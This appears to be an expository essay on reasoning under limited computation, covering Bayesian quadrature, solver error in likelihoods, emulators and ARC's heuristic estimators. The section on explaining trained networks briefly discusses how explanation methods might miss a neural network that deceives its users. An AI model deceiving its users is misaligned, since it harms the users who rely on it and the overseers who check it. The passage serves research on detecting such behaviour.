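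The integral of $x^2$ from 0 to 1 shows the difference.

| | 10 intervals | 1,000 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Actual error of the trapezoid rule | 0.0017 | $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Standard deviation, unscaled prior | 0.029 | $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Standard deviation, maximum likelihood | 0.011 | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Standard deviation, cross-validation | 0.0056 | $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Standard deviation, interior cross-validation | 0.0012 | $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ |

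With maximum likelihood, the standard deviation is about 6 times the actual error for ten intervals and 63 times for a thousand. With cross-validation, it is about 3.4 times the error in both cases. The last row is for a variant that leaves out the ends of the range, which Naslidnyk and colleagues propose for still smoother functions. Their analysis concerns errors in individual values of the function, and for $x^2$ the variant's error bars shrink at the same rate as those errors. But its standard deviation for the integral over a thousand intervals is 13 times too small. The straight lines lie above the curve of $x^2$ in every interval, so the errors add up, whereas under the Brownian prior many of them would be expected to cancel.

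The reasoner could choose a smoother prior instead. When Hennig and colleagues tried one on their integral, the estimate converged much faster and its error bars shrank at about the right rate. The same prior gave error bars that were far too narrow when they used it on a jagged function.

Bayesian quadrature can also estimate the integral that gives a model's marginal likelihood. Hennig and colleagues used it for a model of a star with two planets and 19 unknowns. Their program used the facts that a likelihood is never negative and, in this problem, should vary smoothly. It also selected each new evaluation point to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the integral. It reached a precise answer in much less computing time than two random sampling methods.

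### Putting the solver's error into the likelihood

Suppose a true theory predicts exactly 10.0 for some quantity, but the reasoner only has enough computing power to run a coarse solver, which returns 10.6. An instrument whose noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1 measures 10.0. If the reasoner treats 10.6 as the theory's prediction, the measurement is six standard deviations away, and the likelihood they calculate for the theory is too low by a factor of $e^{18}$, or about 66 million.

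The reasoner can avoid this by treating the exact prediction $u$ as unknown. If the solver returns $m$ with a standard error of $s$, and the measurement $y$ has noise $\sigma$, averaging over the possible values of $u$ gives

$$p(y) = \int N(y;\,u,\,\sigma^2)\,N(u;\,m,\,s^2)\,du = N(y;\,m,\,\sigma^2 + s^2)$$

where $N(y; m, v)$ is the normal density at $y$ with mean $m$ and variance $v$. With $s = 0.5$, the total variance is 0.26, and the likelihood is about a tenth of what an exact solver would have given. A rival theory with a simple formula that predicts 10.0 would still gain on the true theory by a factor of 10, but not by a factor of 66 million.

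This penalty remains even if $s$ matches the solver's errors perfectly. A true theory then typically loses a factor of $\sqrt{1 + s^2/\sigma^2}$ per measurement compared with an exact calculation, which is about 5 here. Theories that are hard to solve are therefore still penalized, though much less. If the reasoner can reduce the solver's error to half the measurement noise, the typical loss is only about 11% per measurement.

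The formula penalizes a false theory that actually predicts 10.6 just as lightly. The correct factor for that theory is $e^{-18}$, but the reasoner can't apply it without a better solver.

Repeated measurements need more care, for the same reason as in the example of balls dropped through an intricate machine. Suppose ten measurements of the same quantity average 10.0. All ten comparisons share the solver's single error, so their likelihoods can't be multiplied as if they were independent. Doing so would penalise the true theory by a factor of about $10^{10}$, while averaging over the shared error gives a penalty of about 32.

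*Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods in Time-Dependent State Estimation for Industrial Hydrocyclone Equipment* (Oates, Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) applied the same formula, with matrices in place of variances, to laboratory data. A hydrocyclone separates liquids by spinning them in an opaque, high-pressure tank, and engineers would like to infer what is happening inside from voltages at the walls. In the laboratory, an experimenter injected potassium chloride solution into a tank of water 15 cm across, and eight electrodes provided 49 voltage measurements at each of 49 times. To check how well a possible map of the liquid's conductivity explains the voltages, a program has to solve a differential equation for that map. The solver enforces the equation only at selected points.

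In a test on simulated data, Oates and colleagues used 165 points and ignored the solver's error. The posterior excluded the true map, as it typically did with fewer than 250 points. When they included the solver's error, the posterior was wider, and it approached a high-quality reference solution as they added points. Including the error took little extra computation, because the slowest step is inverting a matrix that the ordinary method also has to invert.

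### Errors that pass from one calculation to the next

A storm simulation uses a differential equation that gives the rate at which the state of the air is changing. A solver uses this rate to estimate the state a short time later, computes the rate there, and repeats. A probabilistic solver treats each computed rate as an observation about an unknown curve. According to Hennig and colleagues, Michael Schober and others found priors for which the best estimate exactly matches that of some Runge–Kutta methods, a widely used family of solvers. The computing time still grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

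But the solver evaluates each rate of change at its own estimate of the state, so earlier errors affect later observations. Cockayne and colleagues class most such solvers as at best approximately Bayesian. An approach from the 1960s adds independent random errors to an ordinary solver's steps. Numerical analysts objected that real solver errors often follow a pattern. For example, the errors in the integral of $x^2$ all have the same sign.

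Cockayne and colleagues also prove when a chain of calculations gives the same answer as a single Bayesian calculation that uses all the information. Each method in the chain must be Bayesian, and the prior must make each result independent of earlier results once the method's own inputs are known. Suppose two computers each integrate half of a function and share its value at the midpoint. Under a Brownian prior, nothing else about one half is informative about the other, so the reasoner can add the two means and the two variances. A smoother prior violates the second condition because the slope at the midpoint affects both halves, so the computers would have to share the slope as well.

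Passing uncertainty along a chain of calculations can also save computing time. Hennig and colleagues note that running a calculation to full precision may be pointless if its inputs are rough estimates. For example, if most of the error in a forecast came from the estimate of the current weather, a weather service could spend less time solving its equations and more time improving that estimate.

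The statistical calculations can themselves be too expensive to finish. Bayesian quadrature is one use of Gaussian process regression, which fits a random function to $N$ data points by solving $N$ linear equations. The standard method takes time proportional to $N^3$, so with 100,000 points a statistician may stop an approximate solver early and treat its result as exact. A computation-aware Gaussian process adds the solver's uncertainty to the prediction's. Let $k_0$ be the prior variance of the quantity to be predicted, $k$ the vector of its covariances with the data, and $G$ the matrix of the linear equations. If the solver's uncertainty about their solution has covariance $\Sigma$, the total variance is

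$$k_0 - k^\top G^{-1} k + k^\top \Sigma\, k$$

The first two terms are the variance that an exact calculation would leave. Suppose the solver begins with $\Sigma = G^{-1}$ and subtracts a matrix $C$ as it works. Then $G^{-1}$ cancels and the total is $k_0 - k^\top C k$, so the reasoner never has to compute $G^{-1}$. If the solver has used only 1,000 of the 100,000 points, this is exactly the variance of a prediction from those 1,000 points alone, as if the rest had never been collected. *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the method to other solvers, provided that their reported uncertainty matches their errors on average.

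### Emulators for expensive simulators

Sometimes a simulator is accurate enough but takes hours to run, and the reasoner needs its output for thousands of settings. Approximate Bayesian computation would need a new run for each setting. The reasoner can instead run the simulator for a few settings and fit an emulator, a statistical model (usually a Gaussian process) that predicts the output for the rest. The emulator's uncertainty is zero for settings the simulator has already run and grows with distance from them.

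Oates and colleagues contrast emulation with probabilistic numerics. An emulator treats the simulator as a black box, so its uncertainty is about what the simulator would return, not about how far that output is from the exact solution. An emulator that perfectly imitated the coarse solver above would return 10.6 with no uncertainty.

Emulators are often part of a method that Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published in 2001. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, a review of methods for handling model error, writes its central equation as

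$$z = y_h(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is a measurement under conditions $x$, $y_h$ is the simulator's output with settings $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. The discrepancy $\delta(x)$ represents the simulator's error and has a Gaussian process prior. The reasoner infers $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. Leaving out $\delta$ would distort the estimate of $\theta$, because $\theta$ would have to compensate for the simulator's error. For example, a weather model that omits small clouds might fit past temperatures only with the wrong value for how much sunlight the ground reflects.

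If the reasoner can occasionally run an accurate simulator, a more direct method is to compare it with the coarse one. Smyl describes a technique from Jari Kaipio, Erkki Somersalo and collaborators that runs both on the same inputs and records the mean and variance of the difference. If the coarse solver is too high by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the corrected prediction in the earlier example is 10.1, and the theory's likelihood is about 40% of what an exact calculation would have given, up from 10%. The correction is reliable only if the new case resembles those in the comparison.

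### Telling a poor solver from a false theory

When a coarse solver returns 10.6 and an instrument measures 10.0, either the solver or the theory could be at fault. The theory's credence depends heavily on which, but Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term combines the two errors. The measurement depends only on their sum, so it can't show how much each contributed. If the reasoner's prior gives each error a standard deviation of 0.5, the best estimate is about 0.3 for each. More measurements of the same quantity would establish the sum more precisely, but the split would still come from the prior.

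The discrepancy can also be hard to distinguish from the effect of a simulator's settings. Smyl lists remedies such as measuring several different outputs and limiting how quickly the discrepancy can vary. Some statisticians give up on recovering the true settings and aim only for good predictions. That is reasonable for forecasting, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe the theory.

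More computation can separate the two errors, because a finer grid reduces the solver's error but leaves the theory's error unchanged. Suppose halving the grid spacing cuts the solver's error to a quarter, as it does for many common methods. If the theory's exact prediction is 10.0, the solver should return about 10.15. If the exact prediction is 10.6, the solver will return 10.6 again, which counts against the theory. This test needs no new measurements, but the reasoner must have enough computing power to run the finer grid.

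Without such a test, a flexible discrepancy term can protect any theory from refutation. A good fit then supports only the theory and its correction together. Weather forecasters face a similar choice when they decide how much random noise to add to a model to allow for its errors. Smyl notes that too little noise makes the forecasts overconfident, while too much wastes the model's information about how the atmosphere changes.

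### Recent work on calibration and cost

Two papers from 2026 address whether solvers can report reliable uncertainty for difficult equations. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Nonlinear Conservation Laws* (2026) includes a test on 200 random problems, each with two hidden sources to locate on a 31 × 31 grid. The researchers first ran ten trial problems, divided each squared error by its predicted variance, and multiplied the prior's variance by the average of these ratios. Errors twice as large as predicted would have quadrupled the variance.

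This made the error bars the right width on average, but not at each point. The errors were concentrated at the sources, while the prior spread its uncertainty evenly over the grid. A reasoner who used these error bars in a likelihood could therefore penalise a true theory too much for measurements near a source and too little for measurements elsewhere. The paper suggests priors that give more weight to a few isolated sources, which should still allow fast computation.

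*Bayesian Methods for the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) concerns the equations of fluid flow that underlie weather forecasting. Its central claim is that calibrated uncertainty is possible for large problems with modestly more computation than methods like the ensemble Kalman filter, which runs many slightly different forecasts and adjusts them as observations arrive. In a simple example with occasional wildly wrong observations, standard methods gave reasonable estimates but unreliable error bars. A method that also estimated how noisy the observations were did better. But that example has only one dimension, so it is weak evidence about atmospheric models with millions of grid points.

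The computing time Bayesian quadrature needs is less of an obstacle when the simulator is slow. Briol and colleagues note that this time is generally proportional to the cube of the number of evaluations, much more than a simple average would take. If a function takes nanoseconds to evaluate, evaluating more points is usually better. If each evaluation is a day-long simulation, the reasoner may have only a hundred of them, and the extra calculation takes a fraction of a second.

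### Whether the prior over functions means anything

Most of these methods use Gaussian priors because these priors make the calculations easy. Nobody believes that $x^2$ is a sample of Brownian motion, so the figure of 0.029 may not represent anyone's uncertainty. If it doesn't, putting it into a likelihood seems to replace one arbitrary number with another.

Hennig and colleagues reply that ordinary numerical methods make assumptions too, and that stating them as a prior opens them to criticism. The trapezoid rule is the best possible estimator for Brownian functions, so anyone who uses it for a smooth function is ignoring its smoothness, which is useful information. They add that assumptions about a calculation are often easier to check than assumptions about the world, because the program's source code is available and software can examine it to find out how smooth a function is. Cockayne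 and colleagues cite the idea that the prior is the belief of an agent "that we get to design", which lets the designer choose a prior whose error bars are right about as often as they should be.

The function's values can also count for or against a prior. Cockayne and colleagues compared two priors on Painlevé's first equation, a differential equation, and the computed information favoured a prior that allows occasional very large terms over a Gaussian one by a factor of about 20. The same experiment shows the risk of choosing a prior for convenience. The problem has two exact solutions, but with enough information the posterior under both priors put almost all its probability on the same one. Cockayne and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had shortened the priors to 40 terms to make them computable.

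The reply therefore works best where a reasoner can test the error bars on similar problems with known answers. If a solver's errors on a thousand such problems have matched its stated uncertainty, it doesn't matter much that its prior was originally chosen for convenience. No such problems exist for an exact simulation of a storm. The reasoner can check the solver on smaller systems or compare its results on coarser and finer grids, but has to assume that the errors keep shrinking in the same way at scales no computer has reached.

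## Heuristic arguments as a source of probabilities

A numerical solver's error bars depend on a prior over functions or on its record with similar problems. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity differently, by reasoning from its definition as far as they can and guessing the rest. Most of these guesses use a rule that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, trace to the mathematician Terence Tao. If a reasoner has probabilities for two events and knows of no link between them, the reasoner multiplies the probabilities, and revises the answer if an argument later reveals a link. The same rule applies to averages:

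$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

A rule for turning heuristic arguments into probabilities could give a bounded reasoner a likelihood for a hypothesis that nobody can run, even without a record of finished calculations. A logical inductor, by contrast, would come to rely on these arguments only after they had predicted well.

### Twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a number near $x$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln x$. If the primality of $x$ and the primality of $x+2$ are independent, both numbers are prime with probability about $1/(\ln x)^2$. Adding this up for every $x$ below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

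But the two events are related. If $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is 4/9, but for $x$ and $x+2$ it is only 1/3, because $x$ must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Correcting for this means multiplying the estimate by 3/4. For any odd prime $p$, the factor is $(1-2/p)/(1-1/p)^2$.

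| Link considered | Factor | Estimated pairs below a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,490 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,790 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | about 0.94 | 8,250 |

The exact count is 8,169. All the corrections are valid, but the correction for 2 moves the estimate from about 1,900 too low to about 4,300 too high. Christiano and colleagues think that no estimator can guarantee that every valid argument will improve its estimate.

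The estimated number of twin primes grows without limit as the range grows, so the heuristic assigns probability 1 to the conjecture that there are infinitely many. It would also assign probability 1 to the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, until someone noticed that one number in each pair is even. The probabilities account for random variation but not for the chance that the reasoner has missed a dependence between the numbers.

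Fermat's equation $a^n + b^n = c^n$ shows how wrong a heuristic probability can be when it ignores a relationship between solutions. Treating the powers as unrelated gives a 2.8% chance of a solution in positive whole numbers for $n = 4$. For $n = 3$, where no solutions exist, it gives a probability of 1, with about three solutions expected among numbers up to a million. But any solution for $n = 3$ would generate others through an algebraic identity, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there can be no large ones, and the probability falls from 1 to 0.

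Anyone who uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule should therefore allow for the chance that an argument has missed a link. If one in twenty comparable arguments has overlooked something decisive, they should lower an estimate of 1 to a credence of about 0.95.

### Sudoku grids and gas molecules

Different heuristic arguments can give very different estimates of the same quantity. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) illustrates this by estimating the number of valid Sudoku grids in two ways. The first starts with all $9^{81}$ ways to fill a grid and treats the 27 rules, one for each row, column and block, as independent, which gives about 0.00003 valid grids. The second starts with grids in which every block is already valid and treats the 18 row and column rules as independent, which gives about 15,000. The true number is about $6.67 \times 10^{21}$.

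Most of the remaining error comes from overlooking that if the blocks and two rows running through the same three blocks are correct, the third row must be too. Counting the rows and columns in groups of three, and treating only the six groups as independent, gives $6.66 \times 10^{21}$, which is within 0.3% of the true number.

Christiano and colleagues also apply the rule to physics. Suppose 15 balls start at random positions on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at a metre per second in a random direction. Describing their positions and velocities exactly takes 60 numbers, four for each ball. But if the balls are independent, a reasoner needs to follow only the distribution of one ball's four numbers. After 20 seconds, the chance that most of the balls are on the left is almost exactly one half.

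The method takes no more work when there are more balls, so it would also apply to $10^{20}$ gas molecules, which nobody could simulate even once. Physicists derive the equations of air flow from a similar assumption, that the velocities of molecules about to collide are unrelated. Weather forecasters who use these equations therefore rely on a heuristic argument about what molecular physics predicts for a storm.

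### Conditions for a heuristic estimator

A proof checker accepts or rejects a purported proof. Christiano and colleagues want a program that instead takes an expression $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$, and returns a best guess, $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$. They call it a heuristic estimator and propose six conditions:

1. The estimate of a constant is the constant itself.
2. The estimate of $aX + bY$ is $a$ times the estimate of $X$ plus $b$ times the estimate of $Y$.
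3. If the arguments include a suitable form of a proof that $Y \geq 0$, the estimate of $Y$ is not negative, whatever the other arguments are.
4. Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
5. Repeating or reordering arguments does not change the estimate.
6. If no argument links $X$ and $Y$, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of their estimates.

The fourth and sixth conditions are informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it links two quantities. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that meets all six.

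Respect for proofs, the third condition, is especially hard to combine with the others. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1. One argument shows that the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 0.9, and another shows the same for $Y$ and $Z$. If the estimator sets the unknown covariance of $X$ and $Z$ to 0, its estimate for the average of $(X - 2Y + Z)^2$ is $-1.2$, which is impossible because a square cannot be negative. Setting the missing covariance to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ gives 0.42, which is possible. But Christiano and colleagues have no fast method for filling in the more complicated gaps that arise among many variables. Replacing each negative estimate with zero would discard information, and the simplest version of this fix would break the second condition.

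Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. With no calculations, each digit has an expected value of 4.5 and the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits bring it to the true sum, 78. Before seeing the first proof, the estimator's best guess about its next estimate should still be 90. In general, if $\Pi'$ is part of $\Pi$,

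$$\mathbb{G}\bigl(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\bigr) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi')$$

A stronger version also requires the estimator to predict zero correlation between its errors and any estimate it could make from some or all of the same arguments.

A program might meet these requirements without being sensible, by recognising expressions of this form and returning the required answer. The 2024 paper therefore also considers an external test, in which errors must average to zero over a stated collection of problems and be uncorrelated with certain simple estimates. This test conflicts with respect for proofs when the problem is to estimate a matrix's permanent. To calculate a permanent, one picks entries so that exactly one comes from each row and each column, multiplies them together, and adds up the products for every such choice. If no entry is negative, the permanent can't be negative.

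Three rough estimates of a matrix's permanent use its row sums, its column sums and the sum of all its entries, respectively. Combining them by linear regression passes the external test. But for a 3 × 3 matrix with 100 in one cell and zeros elsewhere, the combined estimate is about −2,450, although the permanent is 0. Multiplying the row estimate by the column estimate and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate avoids negative answers for such matrices, but it fails the external test. In another problem, even finding the best linear combination of two partial sums is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the external test is not an adequate replacement, and they had no satisfactory way to state the principle.

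### Arguments chosen to mislead

Even an ideal estimator could give a badly wrong answer if someone chose its arguments selectively. Suppose $Y$ is the sum of 1,000 unknown values, half of them 1 and half −1. The default estimate of 0 is right. Someone who calculates and submits only the 500 positive values moves the estimate to 500, although every calculation is correct.

The problem remains even if an opponent can reply. Suppose 300 of 900 values are 2 and 600 are −1, so the sum is again 0. Two debaters take turns, one submitting 2s and the other −1s. After 300 turns each, the estimate is $600 - 300 = 300$, because each of the first debater's calculations moves it twice as far.

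Christiano and colleagues conclude that a reasoner who receives arguments from an untrusted source must also consider how the source selected them. This matters for theories that require too much computation to work out in full, since their supporters are often the ones who work out their consequences. The 2024 paper suggests searching for good arguments by penalizing each one for the calculations it contains. A short argument that explained the whole sum would then score better than the 500 separate calculations.

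### Estimating from structure instead of samples

Sampling is the usual way to estimate an average that nobody can calculate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* contrasts it with estimation from structure. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues developed heuristic estimators. The example problem is to find how many numbers up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. Let $\lambda(i)$ be 1 if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and consider the average of $\lambda$ over these numbers.

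Suppose a reasoner factorises 100 randomly chosen numbers, scoring each +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and finds 60 even and 40 odd. Sampling gives an average score of $20/100$, or 0.2. ARC's alternative is to presume that the two cases are equally common and that one number's score is no evidence about another's. The 100 results then change only their own terms in the sum over all $2^{30}$ numbers, so the estimate is $20/2^{30}$, about 0.00000002. The true average for the first billion numbers is about −0.000025, which is much closer to ARC's estimate than to 0.2.

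The two methods would also differ if all 100 numbers had an even number of prime factors. Sampling would give an average of 1, while ARC's estimator would give almost 0 until it received an argument explaining the pattern. A reasoner who wants the best available credence should take the pattern into account before such an argument is found. Christiano and colleagues agree that a thousand matching samples are more convincing than a heuristic argument, and that realistic reasoning needs both.

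Structure is most useful for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an event that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, and multiplying the probabilities gives $10^{-18}$. Observing the event itself would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

### Whether every pattern has a reason

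ARC's approach relies on the no-coincidence principle, an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. In 1853, for example, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Below 1,000, the counts are 87 and 80. Number theorists eventually found a heuristic explanation. Prime powers, suitably weighted, should be evenly divided between the two remainders, but the squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1, so more of the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3.

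Christiano and colleagues think mathematicians have found heuristic explanations for most well-studied patterns of this kind, including many that nobody has proved. This is evidence for the principle, but nobody has defined what counts as an explanation, and it is unclear how anyone could prove that large coincidences never happen.

The matching-sampling principle is a more specific claim about programs. Let $M_\theta$ be a program with parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. ARC's first version of the principle holds that some estimator $\mathbb{G}$, given a suitable explanation $\pi$ no longer than a constant multiple of $\theta$, can always do as well as sampling. In the time it takes to run the program on about $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, its error must satisfy

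$$\bigl(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\bigr)^2 \leq \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an average over $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC has not formally defined this term, but it roughly means that the estimate must never rely on the assumption that uncalculated results resemble calculated ones.

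ARC's argument for the principle uses a logical circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple heuristic argument gives 50%. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because parts of the circuit share inputs, an explanation can describe the sharing. It could also be that only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then list the ten bits, and the estimator can check every combination, or check as many as time allows and treat the rest as evenly split.

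In the original version, the explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC's revised version gives the program a second, random input and requires the estimator to do as well as sampling on average over these inputs. The same explanation must then work for many questions about the program. Another version also requires a procedure that finds the explanation in about the time it took to train the network.

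### Cumulant propagation in random networks

ARC has come closest to this goal with cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian. The method works through a program step by step, calculating a chosen set of cumulants and setting the others to zero. This extends the presumption of independence to groups of three or more quantities.

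Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and a program calculates $(z_1 + z_2)(1 + z_2)$. If we track only averages, we estimate the average output as $0 \times 1 = 0$. Tracking covariances too lets us add the covariance of the two factors, which is 1 because both contain $z_2$, and get the correct average of 1.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues applied the method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple neural networks. Each layer multiplies a list of $n$ numbers by a matrix of weights, and every layer except the last then applies a fixed function to each result. The weights were random, and the task was to estimate a particular network's average output over Gaussian inputs from its weights, without running it.

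For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks whose fixed functions are polynomials, their best algorithm takes time proportional to only $n/\varepsilon^2$ if the allowed squared error shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order $K$, its squared error is at most proportional to $1/n^K$. An earlier form of cumulant propagation would not have achieved this, because cumulants in which the same quantity appears more than once remain large in wide networks. Wu and colleagues handle these cumulants separately. When they removed this and a related adjustment, the error no longer shrank with width.

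The algorithms were tested on networks with four hidden layers of width 256 and an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The best versions beat sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations.

The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the network's average output was the probability of a value above 3. The compute their algorithm used was enough to run the network on 5,695 samples, which is of little use for estimating probabilities much below one in 5,695. The algorithm's error was below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, or about one in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

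The results depend on the weights being random. ARC's summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and that the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. The algorithm also performs worse in deeper networks. With eight hidden layers at width 256, it did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to order 4. Even where it needs fewer operations than sampling, it often takes longer because the researchers have not optimised the code. A small share of the operations takes up most of the running time.

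Even the version that needs the least computation takes as much as one run of the network, up to a constant factor. The algorithm can therefore replace thousands of runs, but it doesn't help a reasoner who lacks the compute for even one. The pool-table method helps there because it treats all the balls alike and needs to follow only one.

### Whether trained networks can be explained

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 doubted that the approach would extend to trained networks. Some of what a network learns has no deeper explanation, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". People trying to explain the network have to take such facts as given. But if they may also take it as given that a model always behaves well when asked to, they could miss that it is deceiving its users. The researcher saw no clear way to separate the two kinds of fact, or to decide which parts of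 a network deserved the most explanation.

An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, and accepts facts as given only when they concern outside data. It prefers the simplest facts that imply the network's behaviour, and "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. A network with a trillion parameters should have a single explanation of about the same size that helps answer typical questions about it. The explanation should leave out unstructured details, because the estimator can calculate them when time allows.

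The reply makes the proposal easier to test. For example, ARC should be able to predict, without playing any games, how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning, and its prediction should be more accurate than an estimate from a batch of games. But ARC admits in its account of its research that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning learned structure into advice. The random-network results do not address the critic's objection, because those networks have not learned anything.

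### How mathematicians' conjectures have fared

Conjectures can be used to test heuristic credences, because mathematicians often state their reasons for believing a conjecture long before anyone finds a proof. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. A heuristic argument that treats the fourth powers as unrelated predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and in the smallest solution $d$ is 422,481. A search of all values of $d$ up to 400,000 would have found no solutions and so supported Euler, even though the heuristic argument was right that solutions exist.

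The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, lie on a single line. Before it was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, mathematicians had several independent reasons to believe it. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros, and Pierre Deligne had proved an analogous statement for equations over finite number systems in the 1970s. The presumption of independence also supported it. If the parity of the number of prime factors behaves like a coin flip, the sum of $\lambda(i)$ over the first $N$ numbers should grow little faster than $\sqrt{N}$, and a precise form of that claim is equivalent to the hypothesis.

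Two other conjectures failed that year. In 1946 Paul Erdős found that a suitably scaled square grid of points contains many pairs exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. The main reason to believe this was that nobody had found a better one, although the best proven upper limit was far higher. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

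According to the Jacobian conjecture, a list of polynomials with as many outputs as inputs can be reversed by other polynomials if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the list stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Mathematicians had proved this for polynomials of degree two and for pairs of polynomials up to degree 100, and had found no counterexample. By July 2026, the AI model Fable had helped find one, which refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would probably never have found it.

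The presumption of independence gave little support to either of the failed conjectures. Three cubic polynomials in three variables have 60 coefficients, and their Jacobian determinant is constant only if 83 expressions in those coefficients are zero. If these equations were unrelated, we would have no reason to expect solutions, yet mathematicians knew infinitely many. Erdős's grid also has far more unit distances than a count of free coordinates would suggest. Both conjectures were about the properties an exceptionally structured object could have, so a default assumption of no structure was a poor guide.

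These cases are a small and biased sample, since a counterexample can be much easier to check than a proof. A fairer test would record the heuristic arguments for many conjectures before anyone settles them. Christiano and colleagues randomly sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of its conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition they could not check how easily they would accept bad arguments.

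P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, remains open. Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post of November 25, 2026 that he now feels a proof that P and NP differ is not far off. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), also believes that they differ, but he sees no good approach to a proof and does not expect one in his lifetime.

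Their shared belief again rests mainly on failed searches. As Wu notes, a fast algorithm for any one of the many NP-complete problems would prove the classes equal, and nobody has found one. Researchers have also repeatedly found fast algorithms that reach the point where doing better would prove P equal to NP, but none that go past it. For example, suppose a formula consists of many conditions, each of which rules out one of the eight settings of three variables. Random settings satisfy 7/8 of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that P would equal NP if an efficient algorithm could always satisfy some fixed share larger than 7/8, even if it worked only on formulas whose conditions can all be satisfied together.

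This is much broader evidence than the absence of a better arrangement of points, because a fast algorithm for any of thousands of problems would have overturned the belief. But the failures of 2026 are a reason to give less weight to searches that people made without AI. If AI systems look for fast algorithms for a few more years and find none, that would be stronger evidence that the classes differ.

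## What accuracy can be asked of a reasoner with limited time

A conjecture is either true or false, so proving or refuting it can't show whether 0.9 was a sensible credence beforehand. The same is true of any question whose answer is fixed and only takes time to compute. One way to judge such credences is to check the calibration of many of them together. For example, about 10% of the claims given a credence of 0.1 should be true.

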